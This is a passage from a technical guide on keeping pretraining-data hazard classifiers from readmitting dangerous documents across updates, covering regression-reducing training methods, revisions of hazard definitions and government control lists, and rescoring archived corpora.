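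If an update fails, the developer will probably retrain the classifier on the 20 hazardous documents that the reviewers found. The next version may well exclude those 20, but that is little evidence that it excludes the roughly 8,000 others, which nobody has read, so the retest needs a fresh sample.

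## Training a new classifier to keep the old one's correct exclusions

The tests above find readmissions after training, but certain training methods can prevent some of them by making the new version agree with the old one on documents the old one got right. Researchers developed these methods mainly for image and short-text classifiers. The published application closest to hazard filtering is malware detection, where the methods reduced regressions but often also lowered recall.

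### Why equally accurate classifiers make different mistakes

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average error over the labelled examples. Very different weights can reach nearly the same average, and the random starting values affect which weights a training run ends up with. Each set of weights separates hazardous from harmless text slightly differently, so a document near the boundary can fall on either side. The usual objective does not favour weights that reproduce the old version's correct answers.

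A new classifier can get examples wrong that the old one got right, even when both start from the same base model. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network twice on photographs of plants and animals. The two copies' error rates differed by less than half a percentage point, but 7.8% of the test images were ones the first copy got right and the second got wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports significant regression of this kind between text classifiers built from BERT (an older relative of ModernBERT) that differ only in their random seed. Changing the architecture or the pretraining objective often causes more.

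Adding training data can also make a classifier get wrong what it used to get right. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) added 500 labelled requests to the 1,000 they had used to train a virtual assistant's classifier. Retraining raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4%, but the new version misclassified 3.3% of the test requests that the old one had classified correctly.

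A developer can measure how much of the disagreement between the old and new classifiers is due to chance. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) describes fine-tuning many toxicity classifiers on the same data, changing only the seed, and counting how often pairs of them disagree. If two copies of the old hazard classifier trained with different seeds disagree on nearly as many documents as the old and new versions do, the new labels or base model explain little of the change.

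### Imitating the old version where it was right

Positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = Σ CE(new(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σ [α + β × 1(ŷ_old = yᵢ)] × D(new(xᵢ), old(xᵢ))

CE is the cross-entropy, the standard measure of how far the new version's output for example xᵢ is from the label yᵢ. D measures how far apart the two versions' outputs are. The weight α applies to every training example, β applies only to examples the old version classified correctly, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. In the variant that did best, D is half the squared difference between the versions' logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities.

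Yan and colleagues tested this penalty by training ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet, a standard set of images in 1,000 categories. Without the penalty, the negative flip rate was 6.44%. With α = 1 and β = 5, it fell to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Using either weight alone reduced flips less. The rate was 3.90% when the new version imitated the old one equally on all examples, and 5.25% when it imitated the old one only where it was right. Raising β to 20 gave a flip rate of 6.94% and an error rate of 33.55%, both higher than without the penalty.

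The penalty uses only the old version's outputs, so the two versions can have different architectures. When Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, the penalty lowered the flip rate from 4.89% to 2.92%. The penalty reduced accuracy more when they changed the architecture and the training data together, as is likely to happen with hazard classifiers. The flip rate fell by 1.1 points, but the error rate rose by 4.1 points, from 23.8% to 27.9%.

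### Averaging the two versions

Schumann and colleagues leave the training loss alone and combine the weights of the two versions afterwards:

θ = aθ_old + (1 − a)θ_new

Here θ is all the weights of a network, and a is a number between 0 (the new version) and 1 (the old one). The developer can try many values of a without retraining. With the value of a chosen on separate development data, interpolation cut the flip rate on three text datasets from 3.0–3.4% to 0.8–1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same on two datasets and fell by 0.7 points on the third.

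Interpolation is the only method in this section that needs the two versions to share an architecture, because it averages each weight with its counterpart. Schumann and colleagues also had to fine-tune the new version from the old one. When they trained it from the base model instead, it ended up about three times as far from the old version, and most mixtures of the two classified poorly. A developer who moves to a new base model therefore can't use interpolation.

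That developer can still average the two versions' outputs. Schumann and colleagues found that this worked about as well as averaging weights, and slightly better when the new version had extra classes. They consider it impractical for many applications because each input has to pass through both networks. That objection is weaker for a hazard filter, which processes documents in bulk before training, with no user waiting. In a multi-stage filter, the classifiers also run only on the documents that the keyword list flags.

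Larger groups of classifiers can reduce flips further. When Yan and colleagues replaced one group of 16 networks with another trained on the same images, the flip rate was 1.70%, and the error rate was about four points lower than for single networks. The benefit shrank when the newer group trained on twice as many images, although the groups in that test were also smaller. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found what may be the reason. Groups whose members differed only in their random seed did not consistently reduce the disagreements caused by a change of training sample. Bagging, which trains each member on a different random resample of the data, reduced them every time. Bagging is probably the better choice if the labels are likely to change between versions.

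### When the new version has more categories

Flip rates are especially high when a classifier gains new classes, because each class has less room and examples of the old ones end up closer to a boundary. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, address this by adding a constant k to the logit of every new class during training:

L = −log [exp(z_y + Δ_y) / Σ exp(zᵢ + Δᵢ)], where Δ = k for new classes and 0 for old ones

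The sum runs over all classes, and z_y is the logit of the correct one. The constant makes the new classes easier to predict, so the network has to separate the old classes more clearly to get them right. After training, the developer removes the constant, which leaves the old classes with wider margins. Used alone, this method makes the network worse at the new classes, so Ricci and colleagues add two imitation penalties like the one in positive-congruent training. One trains the network to imitate the old version, and the other trains it to imitate a separate network trained on all the classes without the constant. Training the separate network takes additional compute.

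On ImageNet, with 500 old classes and 500 new ones, the method lowered the flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09%, while positive-congruent training lowered it to 8.09%. The overall error rate hardly changed. The method also worked when the old version was a ResNet-18 and the new one a ResNet-50, so the architectures can differ.

A hazard filter that only decides between "exclude" and "admit" never gains a class, even if its hazard definition grows, so this method doesn't apply to it. The method could apply to a classifier that assigns each document to a named hazard category or to "harmless". But many of the flips it prevents would not matter, since a document that moves from one hazard category to another stays out of the training data. The method could also do harm, because "harmless" is one of the old classes whose margin it protects. If the two penalties didn't fully compensate for this, the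 filter would admit more documents in the new hazard category.

### Resistance to manipulated inputs

A classifier can keep its accuracy on ordinary inputs and still become easier to fool. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compared seven image classifiers hardened against small, deliberate changes to an image. Even when the replacement resisted such changes better on average, roughly 2% to 6% of all test images fooled it but not the older classifier.

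Positive-congruent training made this worse. Over ten updates, it lowered the error rate on ordinary images by 4.6 points compared with swapping in the new classifier, but raised it on manipulated images by 15.1 points. In the most extreme case, the new classifier's error rate on manipulated images rose from 41% to 84%. The penalty used in this training may not be the main cause, because Angioni and colleagues applied it while fine-tuning only on ordinary images. That fine-tuning could have undone the hardening by itself, and they didn't test it without the penalty.

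Their own method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, generates manipulated images during training and applies the penalties to those. It trains the new classifier to imitate an already hardened replacement on all images, and to imitate the old version only where the old version resisted manipulation. This preserved most of the resistance, but it reduced the share of newly fooled images by only 0.18 points on average. For a hazard filter, the result is mainly a reason to include altered copies of documents in the regression set, since a test on clean text would not show a loss of resistance to manipulation.

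### Malware detectors

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, applied positive-congruent training to a problem much closer to hazard filtering. They updated malware detectors on successive three-month batches of Android apps and counted flips separately for malware and harmless apps. A malware flip corresponds to a hazardous readmission. The table shows results on two collections of apps, averaged over the current and earlier batches.

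| Training at each update | ELSA: malware flips | ELSA: recall | TESSERACT: malware flips | TESSERACT: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps only | 3.17% | 84.00% | 2.92% | 84.89% |
| New apps, with the penalty | 1.05% | 83.68% | 1.75% | 81.30% |
| All apps so far | 1.16% | 87.08% | 0.54% | 92.28% |

The penalty removed two thirds of the malware flips on ELSA and 40% on TESSERACT. On TESSERACT, recall also fell by 3.6 points, meaning the detector missed more malware. In the worst combination with another training method, recall fell by 7 points while flips fell by only 0.3. Ghiani and colleagues describe the detection performance as strong because precision rose and the F1 score fell only slightly. A developer who cares much more about leaks than about lost text would judge this performance less favorably.

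On TESSERACT, retraining on all the apps so far beat the penalty on both measures, and on ELSA it had a similar flip rate and higher recall. Antivirus companies may be unable to do this because they receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day. A hazard classifier's labelled set is much smaller (about 200,000 documents in *Deep Ignorance*), so its developer could keep every old label and retrain on the whole set. Developers should try this before adding a penalty, although the image and text experiments suggest that the penalty or interpolation can reduce flips further even when both versions train on all the data.

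Counting flips separately for malware and harmless apps also matters. Malware makes up 10% of ELSA, and the flip rate for harmless apps was only 0.48%, so the rate over all apps would have been about 0.75%. A developer who looked only at that average would have missed that the flip rate for malware was four times as high.

### Old mistakes that carry over

Recall can fall because a new version trained to imitate the old one corrects fewer of its mistakes, even though it also makes fewer new ones. Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, and their error rates imply that the new network corrected the old one's mistakes on 9.3% of the test images without the penalty and 6.6% with it. The penalty prevented new mistakes on 2.0% of the images but reduced corrections by 2.7 percentage points.

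For a hazard filter, the case for these methods is strongest when the developer continues training an existing language model rather than training one from scratch. In the earlier example with 100,000 hazardous documents, the old version missed 5,000, and the new one caught 4,800 of those but readmitted 3,800 others. If imitating the old version cut the readmissions to 1,500 and the newly caught documents to 2,000, a model trained from scratch would be exposed to 4,500 hazardous documents instead of 4,000. But a model already trained on the old corpus would be exposed to 6,500 across both corpora instead of 8,800.

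### Weighting the loss towards missed hazards

No published study seems to have tested these methods on a filter for pretraining data, so any adaptation has to be inferred. The standard penalty has two problems when used on such a filter. It protects correct admissions as much as correct exclusions, so if a third of the training set is hazardous, as in *Deep Ignorance*, most of the protected documents are harmless. It is also normally calculated using the old version's most likely class to determine whether that version was right, which for a two-way classifier means a threshold of 0.5. A filter with a threshold of 0.0105 correctly excludes a hazardous passage that scores 0.03, but under the standard penalty that exclusion would count as a mistake and get no extra protection. The developer should use the filter's actual threshold to decide where the old version was right.

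A modified objective could be

loss = Σ cᵢ × CE(new(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σ mᵢ × D(new(xᵢ), old(xᵢ))

where cᵢ is the cost of a mistake on document i and mᵢ depends on what the old version did with it:

- α + β₁ if the document is hazardous and the old version excluded it
- α + β₂, with β₂ smaller than β₁, if it is harmless and the old version admitted it
- α if it is harmless and the old version excluded it
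- 0 if it is hazardous and the old version admitted it

The last line stops the new version from imitating the old one on hazards the old one missed. Yan and colleagues got poor results when they stopped imitation on all of the old model's mistakes, but this line stops it only on missed hazards. If the old version has 95% recall, missed hazards would make up less than 2% of a training set in which one-third of the examples are hazardous.

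The costs cᵢ come from cost-sensitive learning, a standard remedy for rare classes. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) explains that classifiers trained for overall accuracy tend to favour the majority class, and that assigning larger penalties to the more harmful errors counteracts this. But giving every hazardous document the same cost k achieves little that a lower threshold wouldn't. If a document has probability p of being hazardous, an ideal classifier trained with that cost would give it a score of

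s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 19, a document with a 5% chance of being hazardous scores 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 has the same effect as the 1/(k + 1) threshold given earlier for a calibrated classifier.

Costs that vary between documents can also change how the classifier ranks them. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) multiplies each example's loss by its own cost. Suppose the most dangerous documents cost 100, other hazardous ones 10 and harmless ones 1. By the same formula, a page with a 2% chance of belonging to the most dangerous group scores 0.67, while a page with a 5% chance of belonging to the other hazardous group scores 0.34. The filter would exclude the first page before the second, even though it is less likely to be hazardous. High costs also magnify labelling errors. A harmless page mislabelled as most dangerous counts as much as 100 correctly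 labelled harmless pages, so experts should check the labels in that group by hand.

Training can also use a limit instead of a penalty. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that minimises the training loss on condition that the negative flip rate stays below a fixed value. Angioni and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, training with such a condition approaches the best classifier that satisfies it as the data grows. The uncertainty in the condition shrinks with the square root of the number of examples that the old version got right. A hazard filter could apply the condition to hazardous readmissions alone, but then only the labelled hazardous documents that the old version correctly excluded would count, and halving the uncertainty would take four times as many of them.

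Hazard classifiers are small, so a developer could train the new version several times, with and without these changes, and run the tests described earlier on each result. All of this training would cost much less than training one language model.

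## How a revised hazard definition differs from drift

The tests and training methods above are meant to preserve the old version's correct exclusions, which makes sense only while the hazard definition stays the same. When a developer deliberately changes the definition, some of the old exclusions and admissions become wrong, even if the classifier hasn't changed. To distinguish this from drift, the developer has to know exactly what the old definition was, and it often exists in several slightly different forms.

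### Policies, lists and labelled examples

Chen and colleagues used all three forms: a written constitution, a list of names connected with CBRN weapons and a set of labelled documents. These differed in scope. Chen and colleagues left the list out of their F1 comparison because they had designed it to catch only part of the harm. The constitution itself had two versions, which focused on different aspects of CBRN.

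*Deep Ignorance* defines hazard almost entirely through labels, with 24,453 papers labeled as hazardous proxies and 66,360 labeled as not. The hazardous set includes the papers behind WMDP's exam questions. To keep hazardous papers out of the general, non-hazardous set, WMDP's creators excluded papers that matched their own keyword list. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's creators never shared that list or revealed which question came from which paper, so a successor can copy the labels but can't reconstruct the rule behind them.

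The 6,178 keywords that O'Brien and colleagues drew from the hazardous papers are a second form of the same definition. They also depend on the harmless papers, because a term stayed on the list only if it was common enough in hazardous papers relative to general ones. A different set of harmless papers would add or remove some terms even if no hazardous label changed. If experts relabel some of the papers, the keyword list doesn't change until someone regenerates it.

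Labels can differ from a written policy in several ways. They may follow a document's source instead of its content. For their test texts, Rathi and Radford labeled PubMed articles as medicine and bioRxiv preprints as biology, then had Claude Sonnet 4 remove misclassified documents. Their exam questions count virology as medicine, although a written definition could easily put it under biology. Labels may also cover only part of the policy. According to the AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*, an early safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons identified thirteen hazards but tested only seven. A developer who took the early test prompts as the definition would have missed the other six. Version 1.0, described in *AILuminate*, tests twelve hazards.

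Editing the policy does not always change how a classifier behaves. If a developer adds a sentence to the constitution, a prompted classifier applies it on the next run, but a fine-tuned one behaves as before until someone changes the training labels and retrains it.

### Five kinds of redefinition

How much use the old scores are depends on what kind of change the developer has made. The examples in the table are invented.

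| Change | Example | What the old scores still show |
|---|---|---|
| Widened category | A filter for human disease now also covers livestock disease | Old exclusions stand, but admitted documents need new scores |
| Narrowed category | The definition drops one group of organisms | Admitted documents stay admitted, but excluded ones need new scores |
| Split category | "Biological" becomes "human" and "agricultural" | Whether a document belongs to either part, but not which |
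| Moved severity boundary | Textbook-level material no longer counts | Little, unless the classifier learned to rank severity |
| New category | A biology filter now also covers chemical weapons | Nothing about the new category, though old exclusions stand |

A developer that narrows a hazard definition has to recheck the documents its filter excluded, while one that widens the definition has to recheck the documents the filter admitted. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* excluded about 35 million pretraining documents and admitted about 375 million, so widening its definition would mean rechecking about eleven times as many documents as narrowing it.

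Changing the threshold is not enough to account for a moved severity boundary if the classifier was trained on yes-or-no labels, because it scores how likely a document is to be hazardous, not how dangerous it is. A long page of well-known facts might score 0.95, and a page with one rare and dangerous detail 0.4. Raising the threshold to keep out only "severe" material would then readmit the more dangerous page. A classifier trained on severity levels would help if those levels were accurate, but the audit of top-level documents described earlier suggests they may not be.

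Splitting a hazard category in two doesn't change which documents enter the training data if the developer treats both halves alike. The split matters once the developer gives the halves different thresholds or wants to release one of them.

A single revision often combines several of these changes. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that the 2025 update of the EU's list of dual-use goods added some items, removed others, broadened the definition of "spacecraft", and introduced separate definitions for "satellite" and "space probe". Someone who recorded this only as "list updated" could not tell which old decisions to revisit.

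### Why a lower threshold can't stand in for a wider definition

When a hazard definition grows, keeping the old scores and lowering the threshold does not work. Suppose a filter covers biological weapons, and the developer adds chemical weapons to its definition. Four invented documents illustrate the problem.

| Document | Old score | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical page in the biological category | 0.92 | Hazardous | Hazardous |
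| Lecture on ordinary virology | 0.31 | Harmless | Harmless |
| News report about an outbreak | 0.08 | Harmless | Harmless |
| Technical page in the chemical category | 0.02 | Harmless | Hazardous |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter excludes only the first page. To also exclude the chemical page, the developer would have to set the threshold below 0.02, which would exclude the lecture and the news report too. The old classifier is working correctly here. It ranks documents by how likely they are to be hazardous biology, so the chemical page belongs at the bottom.

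More generally, a classifier with score s can only exclude sets of the form

{x : s(x) > t}

for some threshold t. Lowering t adds documents in the order of their old scores, and no value of t excludes the first and last documents while admitting the two between them. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either, as long as it preserves their order.

*Deep Ignorance* shows how badly old scores can fit a new category. O'Brien and colleagues included documents on offensive cybersecurity, chemistry, physics, economics and law among the harmless examples used to train their classifier. Those examples make sense for a biology filter, but if a later definition added cyberattacks, the old classifier would have been trained to give that material low scores. Most documents would have no old score to compare anyway, because the 91.58% with too few biology keywords never reach the classifier.

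Rathi and Radford found that a weak classifier can filter well at a low threshold, and at their most aggressive setting they removed half of all tokens. But their target was medicine throughout. Lowering the threshold removed more text that looked somewhat medical, and there is no reason to expect it to remove text about an unrelated hazard any sooner than it removes ordinary prose.

The shortcut is more plausible when the added material is close to the old concept, as livestock disease is to human disease. The developer can check this by having experts label a sample of documents that only the new definition covers, then calculating how often one of them has a higher old score than a randomly chosen harmless document. If the share is about 50%, the old scores are no better than chance for the new material. If it is close to 100%, a lower threshold might work as a stopgap, though its precision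 would still be low for rare hazards.

### What happened when governments revised their lists

AI developers have published little about how their hazard definitions change, but governments publish revisions of their control lists, often with reasons. These lists are only a partial guide to classifying training data because they regulate materials and equipment. For example, a news story about a listed germ is no more dangerous than a story about an unlisted one.

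The United States keeps a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that laboratories must register. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* summarises a revision that took effect on 16 January 2025. The revision removed five agents: three species of Brucella (bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people), a horse virus and a crop pathogen. It also moved Nipah virus to the most tightly controlled tier and doubled the amount of one toxin that a laboratory may hold without registering. The government thus narrowed the list and moved two severity boundaries in opposite directions. The health department also considered adding four hantaviruses but decided against it.

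Officials removed the agents without finding them harmless. According to USDA's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), the department considers whether a pathogen is deadly, whether anyone is likely to use it as a weapon, and what effect that would have. Since 2018 it has also had to weigh the burden on research. In *Removal of Brucella from the Select Agent and Toxin list*, issued on the day of the change, Shone (2025) told clinical laboratories in North Carolina that they no longer needed the special forms but still needed the safety measures. Working with Brucella on an open bench remained the most commonly reported source of laboratory infections.

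When a germ is delisted, a developer can reasonably drop its name from a hazard definition's keyword list. But a technical page about that germ may describe methods that apply equally to germs still on the list, so labelling every page about it as harmless and retraining on those labels could weaken the classifier on other hazards.

The list also contains an entry that doesn't meet the list's written standard. The health department had proposed moving the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of the top tier while leaving the toxin there. In its final rule in the Federal Register (2024), it agreed that the bacteria did not meet the standard for that tier, but kept them there because separate rules for an organism and its toxin would confuse laboratories and make compliance harder to check. A classifier that followed the written standard would therefore label these bacteria differently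 from one that followed the list, though each would be correct under its own definition.

The new list applied to existing stocks as well as new ones. Laboratories that held the removed agents had to amend their registrations, and the agriculture department promised guidance for research already under way. The nearest equivalent for a filter would be to apply the new definition to both archived and new documents, and to update the archived documents' records.

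Official lists also differ. The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control*, dated 27 March 2026, still includes the horse virus that the United States had removed fourteen months earlier. It also includes at least three of the four hantaviruses that the American health department declined to add. Neither list is wrong, because they serve different purposes. But a policy that excludes technical text about "agents on official control lists" has no fixed meaning unless it names the list and its date.

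Even the date of a revision can be hard to keep track of. The Australia Group (2026), which brings together 42 countries and the European Union, announced in June that it had updated its lists "in response to the changing threat landscape", but didn't itemise the changes in its statement. A developer who relies on the lists would have to compare the two versions line by line. The EU updates its list more slowly. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the update published in November 2025 reflects decisions that international export-control bodies made in 2024.

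### Hard cases

A revised hazard definition changes the correct answer for at least some documents, whatever the classifier does, while drift changes only the classifier's decisions. Several common situations don't fit neatly into either category.

A developer may describe a change as a clarification when it alters outcomes. The American health department nearly did this with monkeypox virus. It proposed to rename the virus's entry on the select agent list "Mpox virus (clade I)", after the more dangerous of two variants, because it had exempted the other in 2012. But common laboratory tests could not distinguish the two, and under existing guidance a sample of unknown type counted as a select agent, which it might not have under the new name. The department dropped the proposal because, according to the Federal Register notice, it had "implications beyond a change in nomenclature".

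The same revision renamed "Ebola virus" to the genus "Ebolavirus", and the notice confirms that the entry covers any virus classified in that genus. If taxonomists add a species to the genus, the list will cover it without anyone amending the text. A hazard definition that refers to an outside authority in this way can change without the developer deciding to change it. The safest course is to apply the old and new wordings to the same sample of documents. If the classification of even one document changes, the developer should record a redefinition, even if everyone involved considers it a matter of wording.

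Relabelling by new experts is harder to classify, because it depends on whether the labels or the written policy define the hazard. If the labels do, as is largely the case in *Deep Ignorance*, then new labels are a new definition. If the policy does, new labels may correct old mistakes or introduce a different reading of the policy. Having both groups label the same documents helps to distinguish these two cases. Suppose the old experts mark 40 of 1,000 documents as hazardous, the new ones mark 60, and 38 documents are marked by both. The new group has added 22 and dropped only 2, so it is probably reading the policy more strictly. The change is silent drift if that reading enters the training labels without anyone deciding on it, but it is a redefinition if the developer examines the 24 disagreements, chooses the stricter reading and writes it into the policy.

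New science can make an old document hazardous even when neither the document nor the policy has changed. Suppose a policy covers "text that would substantially help someone build a weapon". A paper that was harmless in 2015 could fall under it in 2026 because a later discovery made its method useful for building weapons. The policy's wording would still hold, but the paper's label would be out of date, as would any list of hazardous methods that omits this one. The classifier would still admit the paper, so comparing its old and new decisions would not reveal the error.

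Regulators face the same problem. One commenter on the American revision argued that a list can no longer keep up with engineered and unknown threats, and called for a system based on risk. The health department replied that the law requires it to keep a list, but acknowledged that new technology is making dangerous agents easier to create and promised further review. A developer has no such legal constraint, so it can combine a general policy with dated labels and regularly ask experts which labels are out of date. Each batch of changed labels should count as a redefinition, because someone has decided that the correct answers have changed.

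### Two versions under two definitions

A new classifier that correctly applies a revised hazard definition will fail a regression test built on the old labels. Suppose a developer drops agricultural disease from the definition, adds chemical weapons and retrains the classifier. Experts label a test set of 1,000 documents under both definitions, and 700 are harmless under both. The other 300 are harmful under both definitions, only the old one or only the new one.

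| Hazardous under | Documents | Old version excludes | New version excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both definitions | 200 | 190 | 192 |
| The old definition only | 50 | 47 | 6 |
| The new definition only | 50 | 5 | 46 |

From these counts, the developer can calculate the recall of each version under each definition.

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 94.8% | 78.0% |
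| New version | 79.2% | 95.2% |

A test that used only the old labels would show recall falling from 94.8% to 79.2%, and would block the update. It would also count the 46 chemical documents that the new version excludes as false alarms. The new definition lowered the old version's recall by 16.8 points, and replacing the classifier raised recall by 17.2 points. A test that compared each version under its own definition would show only the net change, from 94.8% to 95.2%.

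Within a column the definition is fixed, so any difference between the two versions comes from the classifier, while any difference across a row comes from the definition. The new version can score higher under the new definition despite a real regression, because gains on chemical weapons may outweigh losses elsewhere. The developer should therefore compare the versions separately on the documents that are hazardous under both definitions.

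Suppose the new version readmits 48 of the 237 documents that the old one correctly excluded under the old definition. Of these, 43 concern agricultural disease, and the developer meant to release them. The other 5 are hazardous under both definitions, so readmitting them is a true regression. They make up 2.6% of the 190 such documents that the old version caught. Any limit on readmissions should apply to that 2.6%, not to the 20% calculated from the old labels. The 2.6% may still be too high, even though the new version catches two more of the documents that are hazardous under both definitions than the old one did.

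Anthropic's experiment shows why both sets of labels are necessary. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the definition by prompting the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with each of their two constitutions, but they graded both on the same synthetic documents. The second constitution scored lower, and a single set of labels can't show whether Claude applied it less accurately or whether it directed Claude to hazards that the test set didn't contain.

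An old test set usually needs new documents as well as new labels, because a regression set drawn from documents the old version excluded will contain almost nothing from a category that the old definition left out. The experts should relabel the set without seeing the old version's decisions, and finish before anyone runs the new classifier on it. Otherwise, if the new classifier admits a document that the old one excluded, it would be too easy to explain away the unwelcome result as a consequence of the new definition.

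## Rescoring archived corpora under a wider definition

When a developer widens its hazard definition, its archived corpora still contain documents that only the new definition covers, and the next model will train on them unless the developer rescores the archive. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes plans to add detection for individual harms. The text its developer has already collected presumably has no scores for those harms, so the developer will probably face this problem.

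Suppose, as before, that the developer of a biology filter adds chemical weapons to the definition. The developer has to settle the new definition, label examples, build a classifier, rescore the unfiltered source and every filtered copy, review the changed decisions, and then issue a new version of the corpus and withdraw the old one.

### Fixing the definition and labelling examples

The developer should date the new definition, give it a version number and stop editing it until the rescoring is finished. Otherwise, documents scored in the first week fall under different rules from those scored in the last week.

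Examples of the new category are hard to find because hazardous pages are rare. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes one method for other kinds of harmful text. The researchers used a language model, with a prompt designed for high recall, to pick out candidates from 1 million random Common Crawl pages. Two experts then labelled pages independently and compared their answers, which produced a set of 491 pages. The prompt had caught every harmful page among about 200 that the team had collected earlier. Even if all 200 were harmful and chosen at random, the miss rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the 3/n rule.

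Commercial models may also refuse to label hazardous text. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) report in *propella-1* that content filters sometimes stopped commercial models from labelling problematic documents, so the team labelled a small number by hand. With weapons-related text, the refused documents are likely to include the most hazardous ones, so dropping them would leave the most important labels missing.

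If experts disagree about the new definition, a classifier will learn their confusion. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of documents on which two annotators agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), two linguistics students decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences. They agreed on 85%, but κ was only 0.46, because chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72%. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automatic filters disagreed, so it was harder than ordinary text. For comparison, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, reached 0.81 when they labelled 4,000 social media posts under a written policy. If experts score closer to 0.46 on the new hazard category, the developer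 should clarify the definition before training anything.

### Retraining a classifier

The usual design is a classifier fine-tuned on the new labels. As OpenAI notes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), gathering enough examples can take a lot of time and money, but the trained classifier runs quickly with little compute.

If the definition has only gained a category, the developer can keep the old classifier, train a second one on the new category, and exclude a document when either score is above its threshold. As long as the text processing stays the same, every document the old classifier excluded stays excluded. The drawback is that the second classifier adds its own false alarms. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a similar method, taking the higher of two classifiers' scores to catch more unsafe documents, although both classifiers measured the same thing.

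### Prompting a model with the new policy

Another option is a language model that takes a written policy and a document, and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI released two such open-weight models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. To add chemical weapons, the developer edits the policy and runs the model again.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on an internal test. The ordinary gpt-oss models scored about 32%, and OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies because the test supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got all of them right. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond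 to about 86% on each. On two public moderation datasets, the two models' F1 scores were between 79% and 83%.

OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than the models, and that the models take a lot of time and compute. Safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's recent launches, although this was for products in use, not for filtering training data.

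*SafePro* (2026) independently tested the 20b model with a custom policy for spotting unsafe instructions to AI agents in professional settings. The model's detection accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 10.9% for Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed policy. Being able to change the policy helped, but the model still failed on about half the cases.

Majumdar and colleagues tested how the wording of a policy affects general-purpose models. Detailed rules about what each label covers, including exceptions, roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.60 on randomly chosen posts, with a recall of 67%. Replacing the policy with examples of past decisions gave almost the same score, 0.59, but took about three times as long for commercial models and more than six times as long for open ones. Llama Guard, a model trained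 for safety classification, scored only 0.14, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower when given the full policy. A developer should therefore check that a safety model follows a changed policy, for example by testing it with a policy that it did not see in training, as *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) did for images.

None of these tests used web documents about weapons, and in Anthropic's experiment a prompted Claude made a CBRN filter worse. A prompted model needs the same tests as any other replacement before it is used to select documents for a corpus.

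Some newer classifiers fall between the two designs. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a model with only 0.3 billion parameters that takes a list of possible labels as input along with the text. The model came within 1.7 points of the best average score on harmful prompts, with up to 16 times the throughput of larger safety models. The larger *SingGuard* (2026) has a default policy covering more than 80 types of risk, and users can narrow, widen or add rules when they run it. Neither has been tested on long web documents about a new weapons category.

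### Storing labels so that a new rule becomes a query

A developer could also describe each document in detail once and apply later definitions to the descriptions. Essential AI did this for general data selection in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. Each document is labeled in twelve categories, such as subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and educational level. A researcher who wants a chemistry corpus can write a database query in under 15 minutes instead of training a chemistry classifier.

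In a test on about 104 million documents, a query for the mathematics subject code kept 0.5% of them and found 98.0% of the pages from 42 websites known to be mathematical. A simple trained classifier had to keep 47.9% of the documents to match that recall. Mathematics websites are easy to recognise, though, and recall would probably be lower for technical passages in pages about other subjects.

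None of the twelve categories covers hazards. Idahl and colleagues do include a five-level rating of content safety among the 18 properties they labeled for 3.0 billion documents, but a single rating can't distinguish chemical hazards from biological ones. They evaluated the labels mainly by agreement with another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, and have not yet trained models on data selected with them.

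A query over stored labels cannot separate two documents with identical labels, even if only one contains a dangerous detail. The main labels in Essential-Web form 14.1 million different combinations, with about 1,700 documents per combination on average. Labels are also less reliable for finer distinctions. Agreement between the final labelling model and two commercial models, measured with a version of kappa, was 0.88 for broad subjects, 0.81 for narrower ones and 0.63 for the narrowest. A new hazard definition is likely to depend on distinctions at least as fine as the narrowest subjects.

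Stored labels are more useful for deciding what to run a hazard classifier on than for deciding what to exclude. For example, a query for text labeled as technical chemistry could select candidates for the new chemical-weapons category without any new keywords.

### Why the old keyword list hides the new hazard

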